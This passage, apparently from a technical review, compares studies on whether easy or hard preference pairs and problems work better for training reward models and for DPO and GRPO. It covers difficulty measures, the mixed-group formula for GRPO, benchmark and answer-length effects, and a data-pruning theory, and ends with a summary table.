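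The best share also varies with the selection rule. It was 10–15% for Qi and colleagues and 40–60% for Lin, Lu and colleagues. In both studies, the most extreme subset did worse than a broader one. Lin, Lu and colleagues suggest that very consistent pairs teach an oversimplified preference.

### Reward models, DPO and GRPO

The type of training doesn't explain the disagreement either. Qi and colleagues mostly trained reward models and Gao and colleagues used DPO, but Qi and colleagues also found a small advantage for hard pairs in DPO. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs did better in both reward model training and DPO.

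Studies of GRPO seem to disagree in a similar way. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* compares easy, medium, hard and random problems under a fixed annotation budget. The hardest gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and the easiest gave the smallest. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on medium problems worked best, while training on hard problems alone lowered average scores by 1.1 to 11.2 points.

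These studies measure difficulty by how often the model solves a problem, and GRPO learns only when some of its sampled answers are right and others are wrong. For a group of eight answers, each correct with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Probability of a correct answer | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
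| 100% | 0% |

Problems that the model solves occasionally can therefore be very useful, but it learns nothing from those it never solves. The two results are compatible if the hardest set in the first study contained many problems that the model occasionally solved. The second paper attributes the losses to problems that remained unsolved.

This also explains how Wibisono and colleagues could favour easy data in GRPO. They count a problem as easy when the gap between its best and worst rewards is wide. A problem with both right and wrong answers has a wide gap, so it is easy by their definition, though it would be medium or hard if judged by success rate. If every answer is right, there is no gap, so their definition puts the problem among the hardest even though its success rate is perfect.

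### What the benchmarks reward

The same training data can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on five datasets under fixed settings. Code preference pairs raised its score on a programming test from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0% to 45.1%. The model's average over all the tests barely changed.

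Selecting data by difficulty can unintentionally have the same effect, because it changes the mix of subjects. This is one likely reason why both the easiest half and the hardest tenth tended to hurt performance in mathematics or reasoning, which would not show up on a chat benchmark.

Answer length also affects the comparison. In the experiment on hard prompts, the Tulu model's answers averaged about 1,500 characters after training on the hardest quarter of prompts and 2,100 after training on easier ones. Training on the easier prompts gave a raw win rate 13.3 points higher, but the gap shrank to 5.3 points after correcting for length, so more than half of the apparent advantage was associated with longer answers.

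The difference in benchmarks plausibly explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues measured chat ability with a judge, whereas Qi and colleagues got their main results by ranking prepared pairs. But Qi and colleagues also tested chat ability and still found a small advantage for hard pairs.

### Does the amount of data decide?

A theory from outside preference learning predicts that both sides could be right. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a linear classifier, the student, that learns from examples labelled by another linear classifier, the teacher. An example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's boundary. The important quantity is

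α = number of examples / number of parameters.

When α is large, the student learns more from a subset of hard examples. When α is small, it learns more from easy ones.

A student with little data first needs the rough direction of the boundary, which examples far from the boundary show most clearly. If the student's boundary is already within 5 degrees of the teacher's, for example, only examples that fall between the two boundaries can reveal an error. Those examples are all hard, so more easy ones would be redundant.

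Some preference results fit. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, each DPO run used only 5,000 pairs, and pairs with a wide rating gap did better. Most of the other comparisons point the wrong way:

- Hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, than on a dataset of about 7,000 in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The theory predicts more damage on the smaller one.
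- The hardest tenth beat a random tenth by 1.8 points on SHP, which has 385,000 pairs, and by 4.0 on Skywork, which has about 80,000. The theory predicts the larger gain on SHP.
- A smaller model has more examples per parameter, so α is larger and hard examples should suit it better. Gao and colleagues and Wibisono and colleagues found the opposite.

These are loose tests, because the datasets also differ in subject and label quality. The third may not test the theory at all, because a large pretrained model may start so close to the right answer that it needs less data despite having more parameters. In that case, α no longer measures whether data are plentiful, and the theory makes no clear prediction about fine-tuning.

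The theory also assumes that labels are correct up to the boundary, whereas human labels on true near-ties are close to random. This noise could make hard examples the least useful data instead of the most useful. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wibisono and colleagues found an advantage for easy pairs even with oracle labels. A proper test would draw samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from one dataset with reliable labels, then compare the easiest and hardest halves of each.

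### The studies side by side

In the table, "easy" and "hard" follow each study's own measure.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Share kept | Model size | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward margin under another model | Hardest 10% | 2B and 8B | Reward model, DPO | Better than a random 10%; mixed against full data |
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Easiest 50% | 7B to 9B | DPO | Better chat scores, worse mathematics |
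| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Judge's rating gap | 5,000 pairs per level | 8B | DPO | Wider gaps better |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle's reward gap | Easiest 20% | Several | Reward model, DPO, GRPO | Often matches or beats full data |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Absolute reward margin | Largest 40–60% | 3B to 7B | Reward model with RLHF, DPO | 5 to 11 points above full data |
| Guo and colleagues | Preference variance of a prompt | Highest 10% | 8B | DPO | 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for full data |
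| Xiao, Kim and colleagues | Average reward of sampled responses | Easiest 30% of prompts | 8B | DPO | 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for full data |
| Xiao, Ye and colleagues | Reward of the rejected response | One pair from 200 samples | Four models | DPO | Best at two standard deviations below average |
| *Hard Examples Are All You Need* | Base model's success rate | Hardest subset | Several | GRPO | Gains of up to 47% |
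| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Success rate | Medium subset | 1.5B and 7B | GRPO | 0.5 to 1.0 points above full data |
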